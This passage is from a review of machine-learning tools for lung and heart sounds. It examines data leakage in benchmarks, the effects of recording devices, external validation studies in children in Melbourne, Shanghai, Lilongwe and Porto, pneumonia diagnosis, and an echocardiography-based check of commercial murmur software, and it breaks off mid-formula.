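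They also found that they could predict a recording's label with an AUC of 0.787 without using the sound, just by knowing which of the six databases it came from. A model could therefore appear to detect heart disease when it had only learned to recognise each database's background noise.

CirCor, the collection behind the 2022 PhysioNet challenge, identifies which recordings come from the same patient. Its murmur labels record whether and where a murmur was audible, not whether a valve is diseased. Khan and colleagues trained the same type of network on both PhysioNet 2016 and CirCor. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out recordings from PhysioNet 2016 but only 0.78 on CirCor, which they had split by patient. The two collections also differ in their labels and recordings, so the drop does not measure the effect of leakage alone.

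### When the model has already heard the patient

Suppose eight recordings from a patient with pneumonia go into the training set and two go into the test set. The model can learn what that patient's chest, heartbeat and surroundings sound like, and then classify the two test recordings correctly without learning anything about pneumonia. This problem, called leakage, distorts test results most when the label is a diagnosis, because all of a patient's recordings then share the same label. It can also affect tests for crackles and wheezes, which can come and go between breaths, because a patient who has them in one breath is still likely to have them in another.

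A recent example is *RespCCT and FreqCCT* (Chakma, Akter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pooled ICBHI with two other public collections, KAUH and RD@TR, and trained a small network to classify 5-second frames of sound as one of six diseases or "healthy". It classified 98.13% of the test frames correctly. But a new frame started every 2.5 seconds, so each one shared half its sound with the frame before it and half with the frame after. The researchers distributed the frames at random over five groups and tested on one of them. Both neighbours of a test frame had only about a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being in the test group too, so for about 96% of test frames, at least part of the same sound was available for training or tuning. Chakma and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "describe new frames from the pooled cohort and not new patients".

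A second leak, which they do not mention among their limitations, comes from the order in which they prepared the data. Before dividing the frames into the five groups, they made altered copies of frames from the rarer classes, changing the speed, pitch or noise, until every class was as large as the largest. The 91 bronchiolitis frames became 9,837, or about 107 copies of each original. They tested only on originals, but most copies of a test frame would have ended up in the training groups.

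Splitting by patient would remove both leaks, but there is little data to split. The pool contains only six patients with bronchiolitis, so a fifth of the data would contain about one of them.

Accuracies near 99% are common in this literature. Chakma and colleagues cite 99.01% for diagnosis on a random split of ICBHI. On the official split, where the task is to label crackles and wheezes, no score in the papers discussed here reaches 68%. Leakage can't account for the whole gap, because the tasks and measures also differ. *CNN-MoE based framework for classification of respiratory anomalies and lung disease detection* (2020) compared published systems task by task, which is fairer. On every task, systems that used the official split did considerably worse than those that used random splits.

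Collections differ in how well they protect against leakage. *Benchmarking of eight recurrent neural network variants* (2021) reports that the team behind the HF_Lung_V1 database kept all recordings from the same day together because they noticed that recordings from one patient sounded alike even at different chest positions. PedResp2026, described in *RespFocus* (2026), covers 137 children from seven hospitals and separates the children fully between training and test sets, but its test set includes only 14 of them.

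| Collection and split | Can a patient be in both training and test sets? |
|---|---|
| ICBHI, official | No, according to several papers |
| ICBHI, random by cycle or frame | Yes, almost always |
| SPRSound 2022, official | Yes, for part of the test set, by design |
| HF_Lung_V1 | Yes, if recorded on different days |
| PedResp2026 | No |
| PhysioNet 2016 | Unknown, because there are no patient identifiers |
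| CirCor, split by patient | No |

The first row is somewhat uncertain because papers describe the official ICBHI split differently. Fraihi and colleagues and *Adversarial Fine-tuning* state that no patient is in both the training and test sets, but Kim, Toikkanen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ensemble Learning with Diverse Data Splits for Improved Respiratory Sound Classification*, describe the split as a division of breathing cycles. Li and Tu avoided the question by making their own split, with 76 patients for training and 50 for testing.

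The SPRSound 2022 test set deliberately includes both children from the training set and new ones. The 2023 release added a test set of 871 recordings from 95 children. The best version of Fraihi and colleagues' method scored 83.7% on the 2022 test set and 72.8% on the 2023 one. Unfamiliar children are a likely reason for the drop, though the mix of sounds may also have changed.

### Recognising the microphone

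Splitting by patient does not stop a model from recognising the recording device. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas, 2026) reports that one microphone, the AKG C417L, supplied 63% of all cycles in the ICBHI recordings and over 80% of those labelled "crackle". Of the 126 patients, 122 were each recorded on only one device. Another device appears only in the official training set, so the test does not measure how well a model handles it.

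If we take the two shares as exactly 63% and 80%, the cycles divide up roughly like this:

| | Labelled "crackle" | Any other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKG microphone | 1,491 | 2,855 | 4,346 |
| Other three devices | 373 | 2,179 | 2,552 |
| Total | 1,864 | 5,034 | 6,898 |

A model that ignored the lung sounds and labelled a cycle "crackle" whenever it detected the AKG microphone would find 80% of the crackle cycles and correctly reject 43% of the others. The mean of these two rates is about 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

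The same rule could reach only about 53% at most on the official four-class score, because it would miss every wheeze and flag many normal breaths. Recognising the microphone therefore can't by itself explain scores in the 60s. It is more useful for classifying ambiguous sounds. On the AKG microphone, 34% of cycles have the crackle label, compared with 15% on the other devices, so a model can improve its score by labelling a faint, ambiguous click as a crackle when the recording comes from the AKG. In a hospital that uses one stethoscope for everybody, relying on the microphone in this way would only produce errors.

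A recording's sampling rate can make its device very easy to recognise. Rates in the ICBHI recordings range from 4,000 to 44,100 measurements a second. A recording sampled at 4,000 contains nothing above 2,000 hertz, so the upper part of its spectrogram is blank. Khan and colleagues, who also tested their network on ICBHI, reduced every recording to the lowest rate to remove this clue.

That may not be enough. Chakma and colleagues also used the lowest rate and removed differences in loudness, but a simple classifier could still use their network's internal features to identify which of the three databases a frame came from, with 95.8% accuracy. Always naming the largest database would have been 58.2% accurate. In their pool, always giving the most common diagnosis for each database would be 86.3% accurate, compared with 83% for always answering "COPD". They did not test how far the network's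 diagnoses depended on the database.

Khan and colleagues found that a network can come to rely on an artificial signal if the signal predicts the label well enough. Their network has one branch for the raw sound wave and another for the spectrogram, and on PhysioNet 2016 it relied almost entirely on the sound wave. They then added an artificial signal, correlated with the label, to the spectrogram. The network kept relying on the sound wave when this signal predicted the label less well than the heart sounds did (AUC 0.825 against 0.943), but it switched to the spectrogram in every run when the signal's AUC was 0.966 or higher. They did only three runs for each setting.

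A model might also use the recording position as a clue to whether a crackle is present. Kontogiannis and colleagues found that the odds of a crackle were two to four times as high in recordings from the back as in those from the windpipe. The small number of patients is also a problem. Li and Tu counted only 32 people recorded with the AKG microphone, so most of what a model learns about crackles comes from about a quarter of the patients.

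Li and Tu also trained a model on one device after another, as a manufacturer might when updating a product. When the AKG microphone came last, the model's scores on the earlier devices fell by an average of 15.6 points. In the reverse order, the loss was 4.2 points. Their method, which keeps a separate small set of weights for each device, reduced the loss to less than half a point. A model trained on all devices together scored 62.3% on their patient-level split.

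### Current scores, and what happens on other recordings

The highest ICBHI score in Kontogiannis and colleagues' comparison is 67.55%, from a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues that combines spectrograms with the raw sound wave. Its specificity is 86% and its sensitivity is 49%, so it misses or mislabels about half of the abnormal breaths. The best score was about 58% in 2022 and had already reached 66.55% in 2024, so progress has slowed. *Clinically Informed Acoustic-Aware Attribute Modeling for Respiratory Sound Classification* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) reported a score of 65.30% as the state of the art, although Jeong and Kim had reached 65.37% in January, and Kim and colleagues had reached 66.49%.

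How these models perform on recordings from elsewhere matters more. Kim and colleagues trained models on ICBHI and tested them on SPRSound and on 418 recordings of Korean children from Seoul National University Bundang Hospital.

| Model trained on ICBHI | ICBHI | SPRSound | Korean hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spectrogram model | 59.6% | 51.1% | 68.5% |
| Same, with device differences suppressed | 61.7% | 51.8% | 72.4% |
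| Model pretrained on sounds and text | 62.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Same, told the device, chest position, age group and sex | 63.5% | 53.4% | 76.8% |
| Combination of five models, training data divided at random | 66.5% | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Combination of five models, training data divided by patient | 63.7% | 61.8% | 78.8% |

On SPRSound, the first four models scored between 51% and 56%, hardly better than calling every sound normal. The Korean scores are higher because the models had an easier task, deciding only whether a whole recording contained a wheeze. Those scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with those in the other two columns.

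Some of the drop on SPRSound has to do with definitions. To match the ICBHI labels, the researchers counted stridor and rhonchi as wheezes, and a model trained on ICBHI may not have learned to do that. SPRSound also contains only recordings of children. But its sounds are not especially hard to classify, since Li, Xiao and colleagues report 88.5% on it. Their model had apparently been trained on SPRSound, because they used its official split with 6,656 training events. So although they call the result external validation, it does not show that a model trained on ICBHI works on other datasets.

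The last two rows of the table describe two versions of a system in which a further model learns to combine the outputs of five others. In one version, the researchers divided the training data between the two stages at random, and in the other they kept each patient's cycles together. The random version scored 2.8 points higher on ICBHI, but 3.2 points lower on SPRSound and 3.6 lower on the Korean recordings. Kim and colleagues attribute the inflated ICBHI score to patient overlap, but that overlap was within the training data, so it isn't obvious why it should help on the official test set. A developer who had only the ICBHI scores would have chosen the version that did worse on both outside collections.

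### Attempts to make models generalise

One approach suppresses information about the device by penalising the network during training if its internal features reveal which stethoscope made the recording. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, this raised the standard model's score by 3.9 points on the Korean recordings but by only 0.7 points on SPRSound, where sensitivity was 23%.

The opposite approach is to tell the model which device was used so that it can adjust for the difference. Kontogiannis and colleagues gave their network the device, the chest position, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the cycle. Its ICBHI score rose from 60.17% to 64.11%. The network may have learned to correct for each microphone's acoustics, or it may have learned that crackles are common on the AKG. Either would raise the score on ICBHI, and the paper reports no results on other collections.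 The results in the table are some reason for caution, because telling the pretrained model about the device, position and patient raised its score by 1.0 point on ICBHI and 1.5 on the Korean recordings but lowered it by 2.9 on SPRSound.

Other methods use patient identity in training. Jeong and Kim trained their network to label sounds and, as a side task, to judge whether two breaths came from the same person. When pairing breaths from different people, they chose patients with the same kinds of abnormal sound so that the network could not tell them apart by the abnormality. The side task raised the ICBHI score from 64.28% to 65.37%. Their earlier method, in *Patient-Aware Feature Alignment for Robust Lung Sound Classification* (2025), gained 1.35 points. Both gains are small, and both were measured on ICBHI.

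None of these methods closes the gap. Kim and colleagues' best SPRSound score with ICBHI training was 61.9%, from another version of their system that divided the data by patient. More varied recordings may help more than further work on the same 126 people. PedResp2026 adds some of that variety, with seven hospitals and nine device identifiers, and so do tests of finished tools on new stethoscopes and patient groups.

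### A general-purpose language model

The models described so far were all trained on lung sounds. Dietrich and colleagues tested whether a general multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, could classify lung sounds without such training. They converted all 6,898 ICBHI cycles into spectrogram images and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify them. In a second round, each request also included labelled example spectrograms from a different collection.

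GPT-4o classified 32.0% of respiratory cycles correctly without examples and 36.3% with them. Labeling every cycle "normal" would have been correct for 52.8% of them. With examples, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 30% and its specificity 42%, which gives an ICBHI score of 36%. It correctly identified fewer than 4% of the cycles containing both crackles and wheezes.

When the researchers repeated a tenth of the requests, however, the model gave the same answer about crackles or wheezes 89% to 96% of the time. Running the tool twice on the same recording would therefore not have revealed that it was usually wrong.

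General models have improved a great deal since 2024, so current ones may do better than this result suggests. The test also used pictures of sound, and a model that processes audio directly might do better. A developer who builds a lung sound tool on a newer general model would still have to test it. ICBHI has been public since 2017, so they would also have to consider whether the recordings and labels were in the model's training data.

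### Comparing methods and predicting clinical accuracy

Benchmarks are good for comparing methods. If two models use the same training data and the same patient-level split, and one does clearly better over several training runs, it is probably the better method for those recordings. Small differences may be due to chance. If the 2,756 official test cycles were independent, a score of 65% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. Cycles from the same patient resemble each other, so the real interval is wider. The difference between 65.30% and 65.37% is therefore too small to show that one model is better, and many reported improvements are smaller than 1.7 points. A paired comparison on the same cycles can detect smaller differences, but few papers include one.

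A clinic cannot tell from a benchmark score how often a tool will be right about its patients. Annotators had already divided the ICBHI recordings into single breaths, but a tool in clinical use has to find each breath itself among coughs and voices. The score is also calculated per breath, while a clinician needs a result for each patient.

The mix of cases also differs. In the official test set, 43% of cycles are abnormal. Li, Xiao and colleagues' model has a two-class sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 74%, so about two thirds of the cycles it flags there are abnormal. If only 10% of cycles were abnormal, as might happen in screening, fewer than a quarter of the flagged cycles would be abnormal at the same sensitivity and specificity. This estimate assumes the model would do as well on a new stethoscope as on ICBHI, and the SPRSound results give little reason to expect that.

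## Lung sound tools tested against expert listeners, devices and patient groups

Benchmark scores come from recordings that developers have used for years. A harder test is to record new patients, have clinicians label the sounds, and run the tool on those recordings. Four studies did this with children's lung sounds.

*Artificial intelligence accuracy in detecting pathological breath sounds in children* (Kevat, Kalirajah and Roseby, 2020) tested the StethoMe software in Melbourne on recordings from two other companies' stethoscopes. *Real-World Verification of Artificial Intelligence Algorithm-Assisted Auscultation of Breath Sounds in Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared a Chinese tool with six paediatricians, using recordings from a Shanghai hospital ward. *Performance of an artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting lung sounds from children* (Hoekstra, Chagomerana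 and colleagues, 2025) studied children with severe pneumonia in Lilongwe, Malawi. In Porto, *Wheeze detection in real-world pediatric care* (Pais-Cunha, Pessoa and colleagues, 2026) applied a model trained on stethoscope recordings to smartphone recordings.

| | Melbourne | Shanghai | Lilongwe | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 25, median age 6.7 years | 112 inpatients, median age 12.5 months | 100 inpatients aged 2 to 59 months | 217, median age 10 years, over half without lung disease |
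| Device | Clinicloud and Littmann 3200 stethoscopes | Yunting II stethoscope | Prototype stethoscope | 15 smartphone models |
| Reference listeners | One lung specialist; a second checked a fifth of the children | Three lung specialists, plus two senior ones for split votes | Two trained doctors, plus up to two arbitrators | At least two of five annotators |
| Recordings scored | 192 of 200 | 627 of 672 | 497 of 566, from 95 children | 1,500 of 2,020 |
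| Who ran the study | Hospital doctors | Hospital doctors with an employee of the manufacturer, Tuoxiao | The tool's developers | The model's developers |

Blinding was reasonably good. The listeners in Lilongwe and Porto knew nothing about the child's illness, and those in Shanghai knew only age and sex. In Melbourne, the people who ran the software received unlabelled files.

The choice of recordings is a bigger weakness. All four studies left out poor recordings, which made up a quarter of the total in Porto. The Malawi tool cannot reject a recording and labels it "normal" or "abnormal" even when no breath is audible, so a health worker would have to judge the quality. The Shanghai tool could not report crackles and wheezes together, and the study left out children in whom a specialist had heard both.

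### Agreement with doctors and listening panels

Nurses in Shanghai recorded nine seconds of sound at each of six places on the chest. If three lung specialists gave a recording the same label, that label became the reference. If only two agreed, a pair of specialists with more than 20 years' experience discussed the case. If all three differed, the researchers dropped the recording. Six general paediatricians from the community labelled the same recordings independently.

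The tool's kappa with the reference was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.73), while the paediatricians' kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.67. The best paediatrician, who had seven years' experience, scored 0.67 (0.63 to 0.72), about the same as the tool. Experience predicted agreement poorly, since the doctors with 22 years and 6 years both scored 0.31.

The tool outperformed the paediatricians mostly on crackles, where its sensitivity was 81% and its specificity was 94%, compared with their averages of 48% and 77%. For wheezes, its specificity was higher (83% against 72%), but the difference in sensitivity (86% against 82%) could be due to chance.

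Overall, the tool labelled 77.7% of recordings correctly, and the paediatricians 59.9%. The tool's accuracy and sensitivities imply that it recognised about 182 of the 264 normal recordings, so it reported a crackle or wheeze in roughly three out of ten recordings that the specialists considered normal. If 10% of recordings were abnormal, as might happen in a clinic with mostly healthy children, false alarms at that rate would outnumber correct ones by about three to one.

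Unlike in normal practice, the doctors also heard short clips and could not see the child or listen again somewhere else. The study shows that the tool labels clips more like a lung specialist than most general paediatricians do, but not that it would do better than them at the bedside. Tuoxiao supplied the stethoscopes and the analysis for free, and its employee helped draft the paper.

The Malawi results depend heavily on whether we count chest positions or children:

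| | 497 chest positions | 95 children |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal according to the panel | 294 (59%) | 80 (84%) |
| Agreement between tool and panel | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary kappa (95% interval) | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.45 to 0.88) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.3% (75.3% to 84.7%) | 96.3% (89.4% to 99.2%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.5%) | 66.7% (38.4% to 88.2%) |

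A child counted as abnormal if the sounds at any chest position were abnormal, which raised the tool's sensitivity and lowered its specificity. The specificity per child is very uncertain because the panel considered only 15 children normal, and the tool agreed on 10 of them. The tool's 91.6% agreement with the panel is also less impressive than it sounds, because calling every child abnormal would have given 84.2% agreement.

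The odds that the tool and the panel agreed about a chest position were about half as high when children did not cooperate with the recording. The study also may not have been a full external validation, because the developers trained the model on various subsets of the panel's labels and did not make clear whether these included labels from the Malawi children.

### The same children on two stethoscopes

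Kontogiannis and colleagues found that nearly all ICBHI patients have recordings from only one device, so public collections make it hard to tell what effect a change of device has. The Melbourne study avoided this problem by recording the same children with two stethoscopes, one after the other, for 20 seconds at each of four places on the back.

StethoMe's software was trained on more than 10,000 other recordings. It gave each Melbourne recording one score for crackles and one for wheezes. The researchers first counted any score above zero as positive, then used the doctor's labels to look for better thresholds.

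| Sound and stethoscope | True positive rate, any score above zero | Positive / negative percent agreement, any score above zero | Positive / negative percent agreement, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackles, Clinicloud | 95% | 86% / 99% | 95% / 99% |
| Crackles, Littmann | 75% | 60% / 96% | 82% / 96% |
| Wheezes, Clinicloud | 93% | 90% / 97% | 90% / 97% |
| Wheezes, Littmann | 80% | 76% / 95% | 80% / 95% |

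The paper describes positive percent agreement as similar to sensitivity, but its numbers don't fit that description. Sensitivity is the same thing as the true positive rate, yet the columns for positive agreement and true positive rate differ. Positive agreement for the Littmann also rose from 60% to 82% when the threshold was raised, although a higher threshold can't make a tool find more crackles.

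The figures do fit if "positive percent agreement" is really the positive predictive value, the share of the tool's detections that the doctor confirmed. Each stethoscope supplied 96 recordings. Suppose 12 of the Littmann recordings contained crackles, and the tool detected nine of them and raised six false alarms. The true positive rate would be 9/12 = 75%, the positive predictive value 9/15 = 60% and the negative predictive value 78/81 = 96%. Removing four of the false alarms would change the predictive values to 9/11 = 82% and 82/85 = 96%, which match the tuned results. Similar counts reproduce the other three rows.

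On this reading, tuning removed a few false alarms but did not help the software detect any additional sounds. The software detected 95% of crackles on the Clinicloud and 75% on the Littmann. The paper's text gives no confidence intervals, but with counts this small they would be roughly 76% to 99% for the Clinicloud and 47% to 91% for the Littmann. These intervals overlap, and the group with crackles had only five children, so the difference between the stethoscopes could be due to chance.

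The results with tuned thresholds are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same recordings they used to measure the results. A hospital would have to set its threshold before it knew the correct answers. However, the best ranges for the two devices overlapped, and a crackle threshold of 0.03 suited both.

The two clinicians agreed perfectly on the reference labels (kappa 1.0), while other listeners seldom get much above 0.7, but this check covered only five children, a fifth of the total. The researchers also counted any musical sound longer than 25 milliseconds as a wheeze, whereas the StatPearls minimum is ten times as long.

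### How devices and bodies change the sound

A simple model helps to explain why a tool might do worse on another device or in another age group. At each frequency f, the power in a recording is roughly:

R(f) = [L(f) × C(f) + N(f)] × S(f) × F(f)

A recording depends on the sound made in the lungs, the share of it that reaches the skin, the noise that reaches the sensor, the sensor's response and the effect of filtering. The software receives only the final recording, in which a weak high-frequency band could come from quiet lungs, a thick chest wall or an insensitive microphone.

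If one sensor responds equally to all frequencies and another picks up sounds around 650 hertz at a quarter of the amplitude, fine crackles would be much fainter on the second, while low-pitched rhonchi would hardly change. Adjusting the volume can't correct this, because it multiplies every frequency by the same factor. Piezoelectric contact sensors lose some of the signal where they meet the skin, because skin and sensor transmit vibrations differently. Phone microphones can have a flatter response, but phones often process sound to make speech clearer, and software that suppresses steady background noise may also weaken a wheeze.

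Filters remove unwanted sound, but they can distort the sounds of interest. The Melbourne researchers used filters that kept frequencies of roughly 100 to 1,000 hertz, to reduce heartbeats and other noise. By the standard formula for this type of filter, about 1/64 of the amplitude remains at 50 hertz and 1/16 at 2,000 hertz. A much narrower filter would blur crackles. A band 200 hertz wide can't show details much shorter than 1/200 of a second, or 5 milliseconds, which is the length of a fine crackle.

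The sensors' responses or their contact with the skin are more likely than the sampling rate to explain why the Littmann did worse than the Clinicloud. Kevat and colleagues suspected the sampling rate, which was 4,000 measurements a second for the Littmann and 44,100 for the Clinicloud. But 4,000 measurements a second are enough for frequencies up to 2,000 hertz, and the filters had already removed most of the sound above 1,000 hertz. The sampling rate can therefore explain little of the gap if StethoMe received the filtered files.

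Contact depends on how hard the operator presses. A gap between sensor and skin lets room noise in and low-frequency sound out. Pressing harder closes the gap but stretches the skin, which then transmits low frequencies less well. Two nurses using the same stethoscope can therefore get different recordings from the same child.

Noise does the most harm when it resembles the sounds the tool is meant to detect. Crying and speech appear as horizontal bands on a spectrogram, as wheezes do, and clothes rubbing against the sensor produce clicks that resemble crackles. The Malawi system reduces this problem with microphones in the stethoscope that pick up surrounding noise, which software then filters out.

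Body size affects both the sound and its path to the skin. Tissue absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so a wheeze sounds duller through a thick chest wall than through a small child's thin one. Shorter airways also resonate at a higher pitch. For a simple tube closed at one end, the lowest resonance is c / 4L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the length. At 350 metres a second, a 12-centimetre tube resonates at about 730 hertz and a 5-centimetre tube at 1,750 hertz. Real airways branch and have soft walls, so their resonances will differ from these figures, but the shift in pitch shows why a model trained on adults can classify normal infant breathing as abnormal.

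Young children also breathe faster. The children in the Malawi study averaged 54 breaths a minute, or 1.1 seconds per breath, while a resting adult takes about 4 seconds. A 250-millisecond sound is only a small part of an adult's breath but nearly a quarter of the child's. A rule or model that uses fixed lengths of time will therefore treat children and adults differently.

### From stethoscopes to smartphones

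The Porto study changed the device, the setting and the patients at once. Doctors pressed a phone's microphone against the child's skin for 5 to 10 seconds at the windpipe, the right front of the chest and both sides of the lower back. Parents made 346 of the 2,020 recordings after the doctors instructed them. The parents' recordings were usable about as often as the doctors' (73.7% against 74.4%), but the parents had help nearby that they would not have at home.

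The model had learned to find wheezes from public collections of recordings, including ICBHI and SPRSound. None of them came from smartphones. The annotators' kappas with each other were between 0.69 and 0.80 when two people labelled a recording, so the labels were fairly consistent. The published totals and percentages imply these counts:

| | Annotators heard a wheeze | Annotators heard none | Total |
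|---|---|---|---|
| Model reported a wheeze | 149 | 68 | 217 |
| Model reported none | 122 | 1,161 | 1,283 |
| Total | 271 | 1,229 | 1,500 |

The model's accuracy was 87% (95% confidence interval 86% to 89%), but it missed nearly half of the wheezes (sensitivity 55%, 49% to 61%), and about three in ten of its detections were false alarms (positive predictive value 69%, 62% to 74%). Its specificity was 94% (93% to 96%).

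Accuracy overstates the model's performance here because wheezes were rare. A tool that never reported a wheeze would have been right on all 1,229 recordings without one, an accuracy of 82%. The model was right on only 81 more recordings than that. Its kappa, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.54, well below the annotators' agreement with each other.

If p is the share of recordings with a wheeze, then:

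accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

If only 5% of recordings contained wheezes, accuracy would rise to 92% with the same sensitivity and specificity, even though the model would be no better at finding wheezes.

The results by age show the same effect. The published percentages imply the numbers of wheezes in the third column:

| Age | Recordings | With a wheeze | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Accuracy | Accuracy if a tool never reported a wheeze |
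|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 394 | 146 | 63% (55% to 70%) | 81% (75% to 84%) | 74% | 63% |
| 6 to 9 | 299 | 26 | 35% (19% to 54%) | 96% (92% to 98%) | 91% | 91% |
| 10 to 17 | 807 | 99 | 48% (39% to 58%) | 99% (97% to 99%) | 92% | 88% |

Accuracy was lowest in the youngest children, who accounted for about 48 of the 68 false alarms, even though the model found the largest share of wheezes in that group. Small children move and cry more, and only 67% of their recordings were usable, compared with 78% for adolescents. Among children aged 6 to 9, the model was right on about 272 recordings, while a tool that never reported a wheeze would have been right on 273.

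Pais-Cunha and colleagues attribute the differences between age groups largely to how common abnormal sounds were. This can explain the accuracy figures, but sensitivity doesn't necessarily fall when wheezes are rarer, because it is calculated only from recordings with a wheeze. The older children may have had fainter wheezes, since most participants were outpatients. Chance is another possible reason, as the middle group had only 26 wheezes. The Shanghai tool was also most accurate in the youngest children (81% under 12 months, 72% over five years), but only 13 patients in that study were over five.

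Sensitivity also varied by recording position in Porto. It was 71% (60% to 80%) at the left lower back, 69% (57% to 79%) at the right lower back, 59% (47% to 70%) at the right front and 35% (25% to 48%) at the windpipe. Windpipe recordings were the most likely to pass the quality check, at 80.5%, so a recording that people find clear may still be difficult for a model. The researchers suggest that a phone is hard to position on a child's short neck. The training data may also have contributed, because a dedicated collection of windpipe sounds used to build the model came only from adults.

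The figures by position are slightly inconsistent. Specificity was 95% at the right front and 91% or 92% at the other three positions, which can't average to the 94% reported overall. A small error probably can't explain the gap between the windpipe and the back.

The study can't show how much of the low sensitivity was due to the phones rather than the patients or the setting. That would have required stethoscope recordings of the same children, analysed by the same model. The study also pooled results from the 15 phone models, so one unsuitable phone could have caused many of the misses without anyone noticing.

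Research on coughs does show that the recording device itself affects results. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (2026) describes tests in Zambia of models that screen for tuberculosis from cough sounds. Models trained on one device generally did worse on another, even though all the recordings came from the same study population and sites. Training on three devices generally improved results on a device not used in training. Coughs are much louder than breath sounds and reach the microphone through the air, so the effect may differ in size for chest recordings.

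Korean researchers are working on the same problem for children's lungs. *iMedic* (2025) presents an app that uses only a phone's built-in microphone and guides parents with pictures and immediate feedback while they record. *Could a smartphone listen for childhood lung problems?* (Sandle, October 2026) reports on a South Korean framework designed to overcome differences between recording devices. To judge such a correction, a buyer would need its results on phones and children not used in training. In the earlier Korean comparison by Kim and colleagues, suppressing device differences helped on one outside dataset but hardly at all on another.

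### Few tests in children with pneumonia

Childhood pneumonia is one of the main reasons for developing these tools. Health workers in poorer countries often have no training in auscultation, and the World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines they use rely on signs such as fast breathing. Ahmed, Sultana and colleagues (2022), in *Digital auscultation as a diagnostic aid to detect childhood pneumonia*, searched the literature up to October 2021 for studies that compared automated analysis with doctors' labels and could inform the diagnosis of pneumonia in children under five. Ten studies qualified, out of 3,801 citations.

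Most of them tested other patients. Five used the ICBHI collection, which contains more adults than children. Two came from a single Egyptian project that included children up to age 12 and gave no information about their illnesses. An Indian study did not report ages, and an Australian one had 20 participants aged 4.6 to 17.1 years. Only one of the ten specifically recruited young children who met the WHO definition of severe or very severe pneumonia, along with children of the same age who did not have it.

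That study included 1,157 children from six countries in Africa and Asia. The model separated normal from abnormal sounds with a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 86.6%. The review gives only a pooled result for the six countries, which could hide poor performance in one of them. Accuracy was 84.1% when the model analysed sound in half-second pieces and about 77% when the pieces were longer than a second, in which time a sick infant may complete a whole breath.

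Accuracy ranged from 66.3% to 100% across the ten studies, which Ahmed and colleagues considered too different to combine. They rated the risk of bias from patient selection as high in four studies and unclear in the other six. The risk from the reference standard was unclear in all ten because the papers did not adequately report the patients' conditions or whether the listeners were blinded.

The Malawi study has since added 95 children from the relevant patient group. However, Mounya Elhilali and Eric McCollum, who helped to develop the technology, worked on both this study and the six-country study. McCollum also co-wrote the review. An independent group has yet to repeat these results in children with severe pneumonia.

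### From an abnormal sound to a diagnosis

Even perfect agreement with listeners would not show that a tool can detect pneumonia. All 95 children in the Malawi analysis had severe pneumonia by the WHO definition, but the panel heard nothing abnormal in 15 of them. A tool that matched the panel exactly would have classified about one in six of these children as normal. The study also had no comparison group without pneumonia, so it could not measure how often the tool would flag a child with a cold.

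The WHO definition requires a cough or difficulty breathing together with a sign of severe illness, such as low blood oxygen. It does not require an X-ray, so some of the 95 children may have had an illness other than pneumonia. A second doctor's examination would not settle which children had pneumonia, because clinicians often disagree about the physical findings used to diagnose it in children, according to Research Horizons' *Study Finds Common Physical Exam Findings Unreliable for Diagnosing Pneumonia in Children* (2026).

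*Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) tested sound recognition and disease prediction separately. The model recognised abnormal sounds that physicians had marked in children's recordings, but it did not reliably predict which group of diseases a child had. The paper also warns that a model can use age and sex as shortcuts to a diagnosis. For example, bronchiolitis mostly affects infants, so a model that recognised an infant's breathing could often predict bronchiolitis without detecting the disease.

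Studies that use pneumonia as the reference can still make the task too easy. Xia and colleagues describe an early acoustic score that detected pneumonia with 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity in a test on 100 people, but the people without pneumonia had no symptoms. Doctors need to distinguish pneumonia from asthma, bronchitis and heart failure, which also produce abnormal sounds, so specificity would probably be lower in patients with those conditions.

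Deciding on treatment requires more information still. The WHO guidelines lead to many unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions because their specificity is low. Ahmed and colleagues cite 49% for non-severe pneumonia, and only 16% in children with a wheezing illness. A tool could help if it identified children who would recover without antibiotics. Hoekstra and colleagues report that their team's earlier work linked crackles to higher odds of pneumonia on X-ray and of death, and wheezes to lower odds of both. The Malawi tool reports both sounds as "abnormal", so it omits a distinction that might help a doctor decide on treatment.

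Distinguishing the two sounds would still not be enough to withhold antibiotics safely, because a wheezing child can also have a bacterial infection. In severe pneumonia, doctors are likely to give antibiotics regardless of the tool's result. It is less clear whether children with non-severe pneumonia and a normal result can safely go without them. BLAAAST, a randomised, placebo-controlled trial in Bangladesh, is designed to test this.

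## Heart sound tools tested against echocardiography

Unlike childhood pneumonia, valve disease has a definitive test in echocardiography, which doesn't depend on anyone hearing a murmur. Heart sound tools often look much less sensitive when researchers check them against echocardiograms instead of expert listeners' judgments.

### Why the same software scored 86% and 39%

Eko's murmur software gained FDA clearance with a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 84% when compared with experts' judgement of whether a murmur was present. *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* (Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) tested the software on 1,029 patients at one academic medical centre, using recordings from four chest positions made just before an echocardiogram. The software detected valve disease seen on the echocardiogram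 with a sensitivity of 39.3% and a specificity of 82.3%.

Silent disease, meaning valve disease without an audible murmur, could explain most of the drop. Suppose a share *a* of people with valve disease have an audible murmur, and the software detects murmurs exactly as well as its clearance figures suggest. Then:

sensitivity for disease = a × 0.86 + (1 − a) × 0.16

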